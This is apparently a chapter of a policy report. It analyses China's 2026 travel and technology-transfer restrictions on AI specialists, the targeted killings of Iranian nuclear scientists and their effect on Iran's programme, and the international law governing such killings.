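The third ground, which matters most for AI specialists, is the loosest. The first applies only to people who have already served a penalty, and the second requires activity that endangers national security, but the third requires only a breach that "may" do harm. It requires no prior conviction or fine, so the ministry that imposes the ban can also decide whether a breach took place. It also sets no maximum length for the ban, whereas even the Russian rule had a limit of ten years.

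Song and Guan conclude that officials may not stop someone solely because of her occupation or employer. They are right about Article 4, which requires a breach. CISTEC, a Japanese trade-control body, argues in its note *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026) that the regulations give officials a clear basis for exit bans wherever national security may be at risk, whether or not anyone has broken a specific law. But CISTEC's translation of the third ground includes the breach, so its reading of that sentence seems too broad.

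But article 12(5) of the 2012 exit and entry law already lets State Council departments stop any citizen from leaving if they think the departure may endanger national security or interests, even without a breach. The new regulations' requirement of a breach therefore gives an engineer little protection, since officials who cannot show one can use the older law. The Manus founders were reportedly barred from leaving four months before the regulations, so the authorities evidently did not think they had to wait for the new rules.

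Article 6 requires the authority that decides on a ban to give the person written notice of the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and the ways to seek redress. On paper this is better than the British vetting scheme, whose guidance does not commit officials to giving reasons. However, the authority need not give notice if doing so could affect national security, a criminal investigation or "similar matters". A ministry that bans someone to protect technological security will often be able to argue that national security is involved, so the exception could cover many AI cases. A person who gets no notice may learn of the ban only at passport control, where border officers tell her no more than the deciding authority has passed on.

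The regulations mention redress but do not create a special appeal process. Under general Chinese administrative law, a person can ask a ministry to reconsider its decision or sue it. How a court would treat a ban justified by technological security is unknown, but a judge who sees only the ministry's account of the danger would have little basis for overturning the ban.

Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told the news agency AFP that the rules give China broad authority and that only actual cases will show outsiders how it uses them, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). No travel ban imposed on technology grounds seems to have become public in the first weeks after the rules took effect.

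Article 4 applies only to Chinese citizens, but CISTEC points out that officials can already stop a foreigner from leaving China if that person is a suspect in a criminal case or if another law or regulation forbids the exit. They could use that power against a foreign engineer accused of breaching export controls.

### Sending technical staff abroad

The second set of regulations concerns companies that invest outside China. Premier Li Qiang signed it on 5 May 2026, according to Xinhua's *司法部、国家发展改革委、商务部负责人就《国务院关于对外投资的规定》答记者问* (2026), and it took effect on 1 July. Article 13 forbids investors to transfer technology that the state bans from export, and requires permission to transfer technology whose export is restricted. It lists ways of transferring technology through people: sending technical staff across borders, organising people to work in other countries, giving technical guidance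 remotely, and arranging training abroad.

Under this provision, a company may still send an engineer to its office in Singapore, provided she does not transfer controlled technology there. Rajah & Tann, a law firm, likewise finds that the regulations create no new system of export-control approval. Commentators have sometimes described the provision more broadly, as a power over the movement of staff. Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations* argues that Beijing could now stop a Western company from moving skilled Chinese workers to a new site abroad. In practice the difference between the two readings may be small, because an engineer cannot leave part of her knowledge at home, and a cautious employer may decide that the only safe way to comply is not to send her.

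Article 13 applies to investors, meaning companies, other organisations and residents who put assets into a foreign business. An engineer who resigns and takes a salaried job in London is not an investor, so only the exit rules could stop her. A founder who moves a company abroad may fall under both Article 13 and the exit rules. Article 13 would govern what the company transfers, and a breach of the rules on exporting technology could be grounds for barring the founder from travel. Managers responsible for a prohibited investment face fines of 50,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $14,000) if the company refuses to unwind it, but an exit ban with no stated end is probably the greater threat to someone who runs an international business.

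These rules could affect more people if the state controls more technologies, and its list may soon grow. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including large language models, agents and chip designs, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). RTTNews' *China Proposes Export Controls On 23 AI Technologies Amid U.S. Tech Rivalry* (2026) reports that the public can comment until 15 November. If the ministry adopts the draft, more of what AI engineers know could count as controlled technology, and they could more easily breach the rules by explaining it to a foreign employer. The draft excludes open-source technology and research already in the public domain, so engineers should still be able to give talks on published papers.

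### Beijing's security rationale

The government has defended the published rules but not the unpublished list. Zhitongcaijing (2026) reposted a question-and-answer text on the exit regulations, apparently from the ministries' press briefing. It says that some people leave China and then illegally transfer technology, endangering the country's industries. The commerce ministry defended the draft list of AI technologies by citing the danger that criminals or hostile groups could use them to attack infrastructure, and said that controls would help to keep AI under human control. Bloomberg's sources said that a main aim of the travel approvals was to prevent technology leaks, but did not necessarily link the approvals to the Manus affair.

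The case for controlling people is in some ways stronger in AI than it was for Russian rocket designs. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, the numbers that make a trained model work, so foreign rivals can already download those models. But the teams that trained them also have tacit knowledge, such as which experiments failed and how engineers rescued a training run that was going wrong. A foreign company can acquire this knowledge most easily by hiring the people who have it, so a government that wants to keep it at home has a reason to worry about them leaving, even if it lets companies publish weights.

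Beijing can also argue that it tried milder measures first. Before requiring approval for foreign travel, it advised executives to avoid the United States and made some engineers report their trips. But it has not explained publicly why those measures failed, and the approval requirement is broader than the danger warrants. It reportedly applies to foreign travel in general, so a researcher may need permission for a beach holiday in Thailand as well as for a job interview in California. American companies can also interview her by video call while she is in Hangzhou. The travel rule might stop her from taking the job, but not from describing her work during the interview.

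### Which right-to-leave norms bind China

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it, so the article does not bind the mainland as treaty law. Under the law of treaties, a signatory must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose while ratification is pending, but a travel restriction on some specialists would hardly do that. The Covenant does apply in Hong Kong and Macau, where it remained in force after Britain and Portugal returned them to China.

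The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 also includes the right to leave one's own country, but it is not a treaty. Some lawyers argue that this right has become customary international law, which binds states even if they have not ratified a treaty containing it. Others dispute this, and China has not accepted the jurisdiction of any international court where a researcher could have the question decided.

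China has ratified treaties that protect the right to leave a country in some situations. The convention against racial discrimination forbids distinctions by race or ethnic origin in that right, so it would help a specialist only if officials singled her out on that basis. The Convention on the Rights of the Child may matter more now that the restrictions reportedly extend to families. If a child's parents live in different countries, the state must respect the right of the child and the parents to leave any country, subject only to restrictions that are prescribed by law and necessary for purposes such as national security. A boy whose father runs a chip company in Shanghai could invoke this provision if his mother lived in Singapore, but probably not if she lived in Shanghai too and the family wanted to go abroad on holiday.

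China's constitution contains no general right to freedom of movement. Article 3 of the 2012 exit and entry law, reproduced in CECC's *Exit and Entry Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012), commits the state to protecting citizens' "lawful" rights to leave and enter the country. This protection adds little if another article makes it lawful to stop them.

The Covenant is a useful standard for judging the measures, even though it does not bind the mainland. A restriction must first have a basis in law that people can consult. The July regulations meet that condition, although their open-ended reference to "other" rules weakens them. The approval list does not meet it, because specialists cannot look up its criteria.

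The restriction must also be necessary and proportionate. The UN Human Rights Committee and, in *Bartik*, the European Court of Human Rights both concluded that knowing state secrets was not enough to justify stopping someone from leaving. China has a stronger case than Russia had if an engineer is about to join a foreign competitor, but not if she is taking an ordinary trip and shows every sign of returning. The Covenant's standard would require officials to have evidence about her plans before stopping her, but the reported list apparently does not.

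The restriction on relatives is the hardest to defend, because they lose their freedom to travel over what someone else knows. A founder's daughter does not know how to train a language model, so keeping her in China prevents a leak only by making her parent less likely to stay abroad without his family. Bloomberg's sources did not give this reason, and officials might instead say they fear that a foreign government could put pressure on relatives abroad. The daughter has broken no export rule, so the technology ground in the July regulations would not cover her, and officials would have to rely on the broad clause in the 2012 law or on informal pressure.

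### Recruitment and early emigration

China may lose some of the talent that its travel controls are meant to keep. Bloomberg expected the controls to make it harder for Chinese AI firms to recruit and retain staff, and to force engineers with international ambitions to choose between staying in China and leaving earlier in their careers.

The second effect is that researchers have a reason to leave early, because officials choose people by their importance. A 24-year-old with a good degree is probably not important enough for the list, but she may be at 32, after leading the training of a successful model. To keep the option of working abroad, her safest course is to leave before she has done anything remarkable and do her best work elsewhere. Inventors in Michigan reacted similarly to non-compete clauses. Once abroad, she may also hesitate to visit China, since the Manus founders reportedly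 found that they could not leave again.

Chinese scientists who are already abroad must decide whether to return. *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, an essay published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, warns that those who do may lose the freedom to leave again. China has used money and laboratories to attract prominent researchers, including Song-Chun Zhu, an AI scientist who left the University of California, Los Angeles in 2020 to lead a new institute in Beijing. American suspicion of Chinese scientists has helped bring others back. Researchers who feel unsafe in America may still go home, but the travel controls give them a reason to consider Singapore or Canada first.

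The effect could also be small. Many Chinese engineers want to work in China because their families live there and its AI companies are well funded, and some may see being on the list as a sign of status. American visa policy also stops some graduates of universities with military ties from leaving for the United States early in their careers. Nusca reported that Damien Ma, the director of the research centre Carnegie China, said incentives matter more than coercion in keeping talent. If so, higher pay and more computing power could outweigh the travel restrictions for most people.

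No published data yet show how the controls have affected hiring or emigration. Even good data would be hard to interpret, because the number of AI specialists moving to the United States had already fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, according to The Next Web. That figure covers migrants from all countries, and most of the period came before China's approval requirement. A better test would compare young Chinese AI researchers with equally qualified Chinese graduates in unrestricted fields, to see whether the AI group begins to leave earlier or return less often.

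## The killing of Iranian nuclear scientists and its effect on the programme

Since 2007, attackers have killed more than 20 scientists and engineers connected with Iran's nuclear and missile work. Most observers attribute the early killings to Israel, which openly claimed responsibility for those in 2025. A specialist under a travel or teaching ban can still work somewhere, whereas killing her ends her work and destroys any knowledge she has not passed on. If a state can stop a weapons programme by acting against its specialists, the effect should be easiest to see in Iran.

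Many of the scientists killed had worked on the Amad Plan, the organised nuclear weapons project that Iran ran until about 2003, or for SPND, a defence ministry research organisation that succeeded it. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh led the Amad Plan and founded SPND.

### Isolated killings from 2007 to 2020

Tobey (2020), first published in early 2012, lists four deaths. Ardeshir Hassanpour, a physicist at the Isfahan uranium conversion plant, died in January 2007, reportedly of gas poisoning, which may have been an industrial accident. Bombs killed the physicist Masoud Alimohammadi in January 2010 and the nuclear engineer Majid Shahriari that November. Gunmen shot Darioush Rezaeinejad dead in July 2011. On the day Shahriari died, another bomb wounded Fereydoun Abbasi, who became head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organisation the following year.

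In January 2012, a bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, who worked at the Natanz enrichment plant. The next prominent victim was Fakhrizadeh, who was killed on 27 November 2020. Iran variously blamed Israel, the United States and Britain for the early attacks, and all three denied involvement.

In September 2011, Abbasi told a conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, that UN and EU sanctions documents had listed the names and addresses of the dead men and other scientists. He had been on a UN list since 2007, under Resolution 1747. He offered no evidence that the attackers had used the lists, and the attackers probably had better sources. But sanctions on individuals do have the side effect of publicly identifying important specialists.

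### The war of June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day war by bombing nuclear sites, missile forces, military commanders and the homes of scientists. The next day Israel's military (IDF, 2025) named nine scientists it had killed and called their loss a "significant blow" to Iran's ability to acquire weapons of mass destruction. They included Abbasi and Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi, a theoretical physicist who was president of a large university. By the end of the war Israel's list had grown to 11.

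*Killing the 'brain trust'*, a Washington Post investigation by Mekhennet, Strobel and colleagues (2026), reports that Israeli analysts had ranked the 100 most important nuclear scientists in Iran and cut the list to about a dozen targets. In Frontline's *Strike on Iran* (2026), a television documentary made with the Post, an Israeli commander said the scientists were targeted because knowledge is the core asset of any weapons programme, so killing the leading ones would set the programme back.

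The strikes also killed the scientists' relatives and neighbours. The Post and Bellingcat, an open-source investigation group, verified 71 civilian casualties in five of the strikes on scientists. If all 71 people died, these five strikes caused about a quarter of the 276 civilian deaths that Iran's government counted in the whole war. Ten civilians, including a two-month-old baby, died in Tehranchi's apartment building. A microbiologist who lived three floors below told Frontline that he lost his daughter, son-in-law and grandson. He had known Tehranchi only as a physicist and the head of a university.

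Mohammad Reza Sedighi Saber, who ran an SPND group working on explosives, was out when a strike hit his Tehran home on 13 June and killed his 17-year-old son. On 24 June another strike killed Saber at a relative's house in northern Iran, where a resident told the Post he had gone for his son's mourning ceremony. The strike also killed fifteen civilians, four of them minors. Israeli officials said they had tried to minimise such harm. UN investigators said that killing scientists appeared to violate the duty to distinguish civilians from military targets, according to a statement on ReliefWeb.

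Published counts of the scientists killed in June 2025 range from nine to 19. The highest is in *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*, a July 2025 study by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group. TRT World's *Who are the top Iranian military officials and nuclear scientists killed* cites a Reuters count from the first days of the war, and The Times of Israel (2025) cites a count by the Council on Foreign Relations. Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark, political scientists who collect data on such attacks, give their figures in Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*.

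| Who counted | Killed from 2007 to May 2025 | Killed in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli military | No figure | 9 on 14 June, later 11 |
| Reuters | No figure | At least 14 |
| Council on Foreign Relations, 23 June | No figure | At least 10 |
| Jordan and Whitlark, 24 June | 10 | At least 14 |
| Institute for Science and International Security | 6 | 19 |

The Israeli military listed 11 people, all of whom it described as senior scientists in a nuclear weapons project. The Institute for Science and International Security added eight names from Iranian media, bringing the total to 19. It found no evidence linking any of the eight to Amad or SPND, but it also found little information about them. One was an antenna specialist, another was an AI researcher who died when a building opposite his home exploded, and a third was Tahereh Taheri, a chemical engineer whose husband was on the Israeli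 list. Sources disagree about whether a fourth was a young AI engineer or an expert in international relations. Ali Bekai Karimi, one of the eight, may be the same person as Ali Bakouei Ketrimi on the Israeli list, because the names are so similar. The figure of 11 is therefore the better count of scientists Israel says it meant to kill, while 19 is a rough count of the specialists who died.

The six deaths named above match the institute's total for the years before 2025, though the institute does not list them all. Jordan and Whitlark did not name their ten, who may include more people whose cause of death is disputed or whose link to the nuclear programme was weaker.

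### Wider targeting in 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026) reports that strikes in the first hour killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and that Washington and Tehran agreed in June on a deal to halt the conflict.

This time the attacks on scientists seem to have reached further down the hierarchy. Salem and Shalev wrote in *Before winding down the war*, an April 2026 CNN report, that the opening strikes killed SPND's chairman, Jabal Amelian. About a month later, a strike killed its head of research, Ali Fouladvand, and eight other people. Members of his family were among the dead, according to Ynet's *IDF strikes infrastructure in Iran; reports*.

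CNN also described the funeral of Mohammad Reza Kia, a much less prominent man. Its reporters could establish only that he had been a doctoral candidate in nuclear engineering from 2010 to 2017 and had written a few papers. In *32-year-old Iranian scientist who was identified by DNA 10 days after martyrdom* (2026), Iran's state broadcaster Press TV describes Mahsa Taheri, a missile scientist who also died in the war.

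An Israeli security source told CNN that the targets included laboratories, libraries, archives and the people working in them, as well as "the ranks that could replace them". Israel was also striking particular university departments. If the source described the policy accurately, Israel had moved from targeting about a dozen chosen individuals towards targeting a class of people, some of whom had done nothing except acquire a relevant skill. The evidence is one anonymous official's account and a few deaths, and CNN could not find out what Kia was working on or exactly how he died. Neither Israel nor Iran seems to have published a total for scientists killed in 2026.

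### Whether Iran had a weapons programme to delay

Ali Larijani, Iran's security chief, whom Israel killed in March 2026, told Frontline in 2025 that the country had never intended to build a bomb. Mohammad Eslami, the head of the Atomic Energy Organisation, told the same programme that the killings had "zero impact" because the dead were university lecturers who did not work for him. His account may be narrowly true, since any weapons research belonged to SPND, but it is a poor description of Abbasi, who had run Eslami's organisation from 2011 to 2013. Not long before his death, Abbasi had also said on Iranian television that Iran could make nuclear weapons and that he would work on them if asked.

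American intelligence agencies found no evidence that Iran was trying to build a nuclear weapon, according to Salem and Shalev. From 2023, however, the CIA gathered intelligence that SPND researchers were exploring faster ways to build one in case Khamenei lifted his religious ban, Mekhennet and colleagues reported. The CIA estimated that a crude device would take about six months. Neither the CIA nor Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, believed that Iran had started building a bomb, but Israeli analysts worried that they might not notice in time if it did.

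Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said in 2025 that his inspectors had no credible information that Iran was developing a weapon, though its stock of highly enriched uranium worried him. By March 2026 he would not say how close Iran was to a weapon, because his inspectors had lost access to the main sites.

These assessments suggest that Iran was not building a bomb and had not yet decided to. The killings could therefore delay a bomb only by lengthening the time Iran would need to build one after deciding to do so, and nobody can observe that time directly.

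### What the dead scientists knew

The Institute for Science and International Security has made the most detailed argument that the killings worked. Nine of the 11 men on the Israeli list had worked on Amad. All 11 had ties to SPND, and at least six had been senior managers there. Their average age was 60. Six were experts in explosives and at least three in computer simulation. Others specialised in test measurements or were linked to buying equipment abroad.

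According to the institute, which thinks the 2025 campaign succeeded, Iran lost management experience that is hard to acquire. In such a secretive programme, it argues, probably only a few people knew how all the parts were meant to work together. By contrast, it considers the earlier, isolated killings disruptive in the short term but manageable in the long term.

The profiles draw on American sanctions notices, Iranian obituaries, claims by unnamed officials and Iranian documents that Israel stole in 2018. These sources are good evidence of what many of the men did on Amad, but much weaker evidence of what they were doing in 2025. The claim that only a few people understood the whole project is an inference from the programme's secrecy.

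The case of Qian Xuesen gives the inference some support, since his skills were still valuable to China after five years away from secret work. But the Iranians had had about 20 years since Amad to pass on their tacit knowledge. Ten of the 11 had held university posts, and Tehranchi had supervised dozens of theses. According to minutes from 2003 quoted by the institute, Tehranchi urged his colleagues to document all their past work, and Alimohammadi warned them not to lose good staff. Israel apparently destroyed a copy of the resulting archive in June 2025, but Iran may have others.

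Tobey doubts that attackers can identify the right people. A weapons programme has hundreds of important staff, and the most useful target is whoever can solve the next problem, not necessarily whoever solved the last one. As a project matures, engineers and technicians can become more important than senior scientists. Tobey also thinks the US Army would very likely have found another capable manager if Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, had died during the war.

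Fakhrizadeh's death was the closest thing to a test of that claim in Iran. A few days after it, Perkovich (2020), in *Why Was Iran's Top Nuclear Scientist Assassinated?*, questioned whether losing one top official would significantly slow a weapons effort. The CIA believed that about three years later Fakhrizadeh's organisation was looking for a faster route to a bomb, so losing its founder had evidently not paralysed it. But he left behind senior colleagues who knew the work, and Israel killed many of them in June 2025. Tobey's argument applies less well to a campaign that also kills the likely successors.

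The profiles also suggest a limit to what the teaching bans could achieve. At least three of the 11 earned their doctorates in Russia before the UN ban, in 1997, 1998 and 2004, and most of the others earned theirs in Iran. A ban on admitting Iranians to Delft would have made little difference to this group even if the Dutch had introduced it ten years earlier.

### Iran's response to the killings

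Within days of Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law that ordered more uranium enrichment and threatened to restrict inspections. Legislators had been preparing the bill before he died, so the killing probably sped it up rather than caused it. Iran was enriching uranium to 20 per cent by January 2021 and, after sabotage at Natanz, to 60 per cent by April. By 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of the 60 per cent material, which is close to weapons grade.

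This is evidence that the killing did not make Iran more cautious, but not that weapons research continued at the same speed, because enrichment is a different activity with different staff. The public record is much better on enrichment, where inspectors could weigh uranium, than on weapon design, which the killings were mainly meant to stop.

Tobey warned in 2012 that the killings would give Iran a reason, or at least a pretext, to hide its scientists from inspectors. The Associated Press had reported in December 2011 that Iran would not let the IAEA question Asghar Hashemitabar, an explosives specialist whom Israel killed in 2025. After the June 2025 war, Iran kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. With less access, foreign governments know less about what remains of the programme and who is working on it. But Iran had obstructed inspectors before 2010, and in 2025 it could cite the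 bombing as well as the killings.

Tobey's other main fear, that the killings would harden Iran against a negotiated settlement, looks weaker in hindsight. The killings may have made the talks harder, but Iran reached an interim nuclear deal in November 2013, less than two years after Ahmadi Roshan's death, and the full agreement in 2015.

Iran also tried to make its knowledge harder to destroy. Abbasi said in April 2025, according to Padovan's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?*, that the country had spread nuclear expertise across its universities and research institutes. Iran had reportedly also given key specialists deputies who could replace them. After the June war the authorities moved surviving scientists and their families to secure villas in Tehran and on the northern coast, and replaced those who taught at universities.

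These precautions may interrupt the passing on of skills, because a scientist who lives under guard and is barred from his classroom can no longer train students in the ordinary way. The president of Shahid Beheshti University, which lost five professors, said that the gap would take time to fill but that Iran could fill it. His assessment is more believable than Eslami's claim of "zero impact".

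### Separating the killings from the bombing

Israeli, American and IAEA officials told the Post that Iran's nuclear work had probably been set back by years. Their estimate covers everything that happened in June 2025. Within 12 days, Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, destroyed the plant at Isfahan that turned enriched uranium into metal, and damaged other facilities for weapons research.

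The delays from the killings and from the loss of the metal plant cannot be added together, because they may overlap. Suppose that Iran needs three years to rebuild the plant and two years to train new weapon designers, and can do both at once. The killings then add no delay, because the designers will be ready before the plant. If training takes four years, the killings add one year. The true figures are unknown, and even Iran may not know how long it would need to replace a team that had worked together for 20 years.

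Iran's actions between the two wars do not show whether the killings held back its nuclear programme. Reporters working with Frontline found no sign of large-scale rebuilding at Natanz, Fordow or Isfahan before February 2026. A shortage of experts could explain this, but so could fear of another attack or a political decision to wait. Iran did rebuild the missile factories that Israel had hit, although it had also lost missile specialists and commanders. An analyst who studied the factories could not tell whether they contained new machines.

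In April 2026 Nicole Grajewski, a nuclear specialist at Sciences Po in Paris, told CNN that Iran still had enough uranium and technical knowledge for a simple type of bomb. She said that if the war stopped, Iran could in theory begin a rapid weapons effort "within one to two years". The difference between her estimate and the CIA's earlier estimate of six months doesn't measure the effect of the killings, because the two come from different people with different assumptions, and Grajewski was speaking after two bombing campaigns. Still, she evidently thought enough expertise had survived both rounds of killing. Padovan likewise concluded that Israel had delayed the programme by years but had not cut the next generation of scientists off from the last.

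The killings of 2010 to 2012 would be a better test because nobody was bombing the nuclear sites then, but the American and Israeli computer virus Stuxnet had wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz shortly before, and sanctions were tightening. Iran still increased its installed centrifuges to about 19,000 by 2013. The death of Ahmadi Roshan, who had worked at Natanz, did not stop the expansion there. The number of centrifuges does not show how the killings affected secret weapons research.

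### Earlier campaigns against German, Egyptian and Iraqi projects

Jordan and Whitlark have collected nearly 100 cases from 1944 to 2025 in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to keep an adversary from getting weapons of mass destruction. They attribute the attacks to at least four countries, mostly the United States and Israel, and found that nine national nuclear programmes had been targeted. Since 1950, scientists working for Egypt, Iran and Iraq have been targeted most often. In the Georgia Tech article, they concluded that targeting scientists may delay a nuclear programme but is unlikely to destroy it, and may make a government want nuclear weapons more.

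That conclusion is plausible, but a count of cases cannot establish it. The dataset combines the capture of German physicists in 1945 with assassinations, which work differently. States also target the programmes they fear most, which may be the hardest to stop by any method. Individual cases show more clearly what targeting can do.

American officials planned first to kidnap and later perhaps to kill Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist. In December 1944 they sent an armed agent to hear him lecture in Zurich, with orders to act if he gave any sign that a German bomb was close. Heisenberg gave no such sign, and the agent let him live. Germany was not close to completing a bomb, so killing him would not have delayed one. According to Tobey, the Allied scientists who knew Heisenberg tended to overestimate his role.

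Egypt is the better example for supporters of killing scientists. In 1962 Mossad began a campaign against German specialists helping Egypt build missiles. It killed Heinz Krug, whose company bought parts for the project, tried to kill Hans Kleinwächter, an electronics expert, and reportedly sent threats to others. Most of the Germans had left by the mid-1960s, and the project failed. But West Germany had also encouraged them to return by helping them find jobs, and the missiles had serious technical problems. The campaign probably contributed to the failure, though it is hard to say how much.

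The same approach may have backfired in Iraq, but the evidence that killing a scientist had this effect is weak. In June 1980 an unknown attacker beat Yahia El-Meshad, the head of Iraq's nuclear programme, to death in a Paris hotel. That year Mossad allegedly bombed an Italian engineer's home and his firm as a warning to Europeans who worked for Iraq. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor a year later. Iraq responded with a much larger secret enrichment programme, which lasted until the Gulf War of 1991. Historians who have studied Iraqi sources attribute this expansion mainly to the bombing of the reactor.

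One Iraqi project did depend heavily on a single man. Gerald Bull, a Canadian artillery engineer, was designing a giant gun for Iraq when he was shot dead outside his Brussels apartment in March 1990. The gun was never finished, but that may also be because British customs officers seized parts of the barrel a few weeks later.

### Deterring recruits

During the June 2025 war, Israel used social media to threaten a much larger group of Iranian scientists, warning that anyone who worked on nuclear weapons would die. It also offered rewards to informants. The Institute for Science and International Security took the message to mean that scientists might also be endangering their families' lives. The threats could matter more than the killings, because most of the 100 scientists Israel had ranked survived the war.

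No published data show whether the threats deterred people from nuclear work. Applications to Iranian nuclear engineering departments and resignations from SPND would be useful evidence, but Iran has reasons to conceal both. Abbasi took charge of the Atomic Energy Organisation within months of surviving the bomb in 2010, and he remained publicly committed to nuclear work until he died. But he was a veteran of the Revolutionary Guards, and a 22-year-old choosing between nuclear physics and software may weigh the danger differently. The government honours dead scientists as martyrs, and thousands of people attended the funerals in 2025. Jordan and Whitlark warn that this can increase support for the government and its programme.

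The threat of assassination deters weapons work best when scientists who avoid that work are safe. In June 2025 a physicist could still hope that avoiding it would protect him. If CNN's source was right, people were targeted in 2026 merely for being able to replace a weapons scientist. Students may respond by avoiding nuclear engineering, including its uses in medicine and reactor safety. But specialists already in the field have less reason to refuse weapons work if refusing does not protect them. The deaths of relatives could also push scientists either way, since some may leave to protect their children and others may stay to avenge those killed.

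The German engineers in Egypt could escape the danger by going home to other jobs. An Iranian who wants to leave weapons work has fewer choices. His government may not let him go, and countries that want him to stop, such as the United States and the Netherlands, may refuse him entry because of that work.

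## Whether the law permits killing a weapons scientist

Three bodies of law may apply when a state kills another country's scientist. Human rights law protects life in peace and in war. The UN Charter limits when one state may use force against another. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, applies only during an armed conflict and determines whom the parties may attack.

In 2020 Agnès Callamard, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, reported on the American drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. According to the extract in The Iran Primer's *UN: Soleimani Killing "Unlawful"*, she held that a targeted killing must be legal under every body of law that applies to it. Killing a particular scientist can therefore be a crime even in a lawful war, and it can be unlawful even if the scientist is a lawful target, when the state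 had no right to start the war.

### Whether there was an armed conflict

The law gives an attacker much more freedom during an armed conflict, so it matters when one begins. Callamard treated the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020 as having happened outside armed conflict. Mary Ellen O'Connell, an international lawyer at the University of Notre Dame, takes the same view of Israel's assassinations in general. She argues in Verfassungsblog's *U.S. Attacks on Iran* (2025) that an armed conflict is an intense exchange of fighting between armed groups, and that a one-sided killing is not an exchange. By that definition, the bombings of 2010 to 2012 also fall outside the law of war.

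Lawyers disagree more about whether the law of war covered the strikes that opened Israel's 12-day war with Iran on 13 June 2025. In *Beyond the Reactor* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), Aaron Dumont and Kai Budelmann apply the "first shot doctrine", under which the law of war takes effect as soon as one state attacks another, so it would cover those strikes. O'Connell thinks no armed conflict existed when the strikes began, because months had passed since Israel and Iran last exchanged fire. If she is right, peacetime law fully protected the scientists who died in the first minutes.

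Geoffrey Corn and Orde Kittrie hold that a conflict was already under way before 13 June. Others who take that view point to Iran's support for Hamas and the Houthis. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Defending international law in the attacks on Iran*, O'Connell replies that arming one side does not make a state a party to a war; otherwise, NATO members would be at war with Russia over Ukraine.

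The first-shot doctrine usually helps the people it covers. A soldier captured in the first hour of a war, for example, is protected as a prisoner of war. But the doctrine works against a targeted scientist, because the missile strike that kills him can also bring the more permissive law of armed conflict into force, and lawyers then judge the strike under that law.

### Killings outside an armed conflict

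Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids states to take life arbitrarily, and states may not suspend this ban even in a public emergency. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* (2019) explains what counts as arbitrary. The committee accepts killing in self-defence only as a last resort against a threat of imminent death or serious injury, and it sets a similar limit for the police. It allows intentional killing only when strictly necessary to protect life from an imminent threat.

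A scientist at a desk rarely poses a threat of that kind. In Völkerrechtsblog's *One man's martyr is another man's malignant nuclear missile designer*, Henning Büttner applied the test to Fakhrizadeh, assuming that a foreign state had killed him. Büttner concluded that the killing was probably arbitrary because, even if Iran had a warhead programme and Fakhrizadeh ran it, nothing indicated that the weapon was close to completion. Callamard was more categorical. According to Israel National News, she wrote that a targeted killing abroad and outside an armed conflict violates both the ban on arbitrary killing and the UN Charter.

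A defender of the killings would object that the imminence rule is unworkable for nuclear weapons, because by the time an attack is imminent the bomb exists and shooting its designer achieves nothing. The objection has some force, but a state that fears a bomb in five years has time to try sanctions, inspections, negotiation or sabotage of equipment, and killing is not a last resort while those options remain. The same general comment requires states to take "all necessary measures" against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, but the committee added that states must do so in accordance with their international obligations, which include article 6.

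Whether the Covenant binds a state that kills abroad is also disputed. Article 2 obliges each state to respect the rights of people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and Fakhrizadeh died near Tehran. Israel and the United States, which have both ratified the Covenant, have long maintained that it does not apply to their actions outside their own territory. The International Court of Justice rejected that position in its 2004 opinion on the wall Israel was building in the West Bank. But that opinion concerned territory Israel occupied, and whoever killed Fakhrizadeh with a remotely operated machine gun controlled no territory in Iran.

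The Human Rights Committee closed this gap in its general comment, though the comment is not binding. Under it, a state owes the duty to anyone whose right to life its activities affect in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable manner", which plainly includes the target of a planned assassination. European judges have been more cautious. In *Banković* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights held that people killed when NATO bombed a Belgrade television station had not been within the bombing states' jurisdiction. Büttner preferred an English judge's view that killing someone is the ultimate form of physical control over him, but the Court of Appeal in London later declined to go that far.

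The European Court has since moved closer to Büttner's position. In *Carter v. Russia* (2021), it held Russia responsible for poisoning Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian security officer, in London. The judges reasoned that Russia's agents had exercised power over his life by targeting him personally. Fakhrizadeh's death resembles that case more than an air raid. The ruling does not bind Israel, the United States or Iran. Under the narrow view, though, a state would have to respect the right to life of a scientist it had arrested but not of one it shot from a distance, which is hard to defend.

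### Whether the resort to force was lawful

The UN Charter bans states from using force against each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Some lawyers think a single killing is too small to count as force under the Charter. Büttner disagreed in Fakhrizadeh's case, because the killers were apparently trying to change Iran's policy for years to come.

In June 2025 Israel told the Security Council that it was acting in self-defence. According to Völkerrechtsblog, Israel's representative cited Iran's enrichment, its work on detonation systems and its recruitment of more nuclear scientists. O'Connell rejects the claim because the UN Charter allows self-defence only "if an armed attack occurs". According to Mekay (2025), *Airstrikes on Iran*, Federica D'Alessandra of the International Bar Association thinks a state may act before an attack if the threat is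 imminent, but must produce the evidence.

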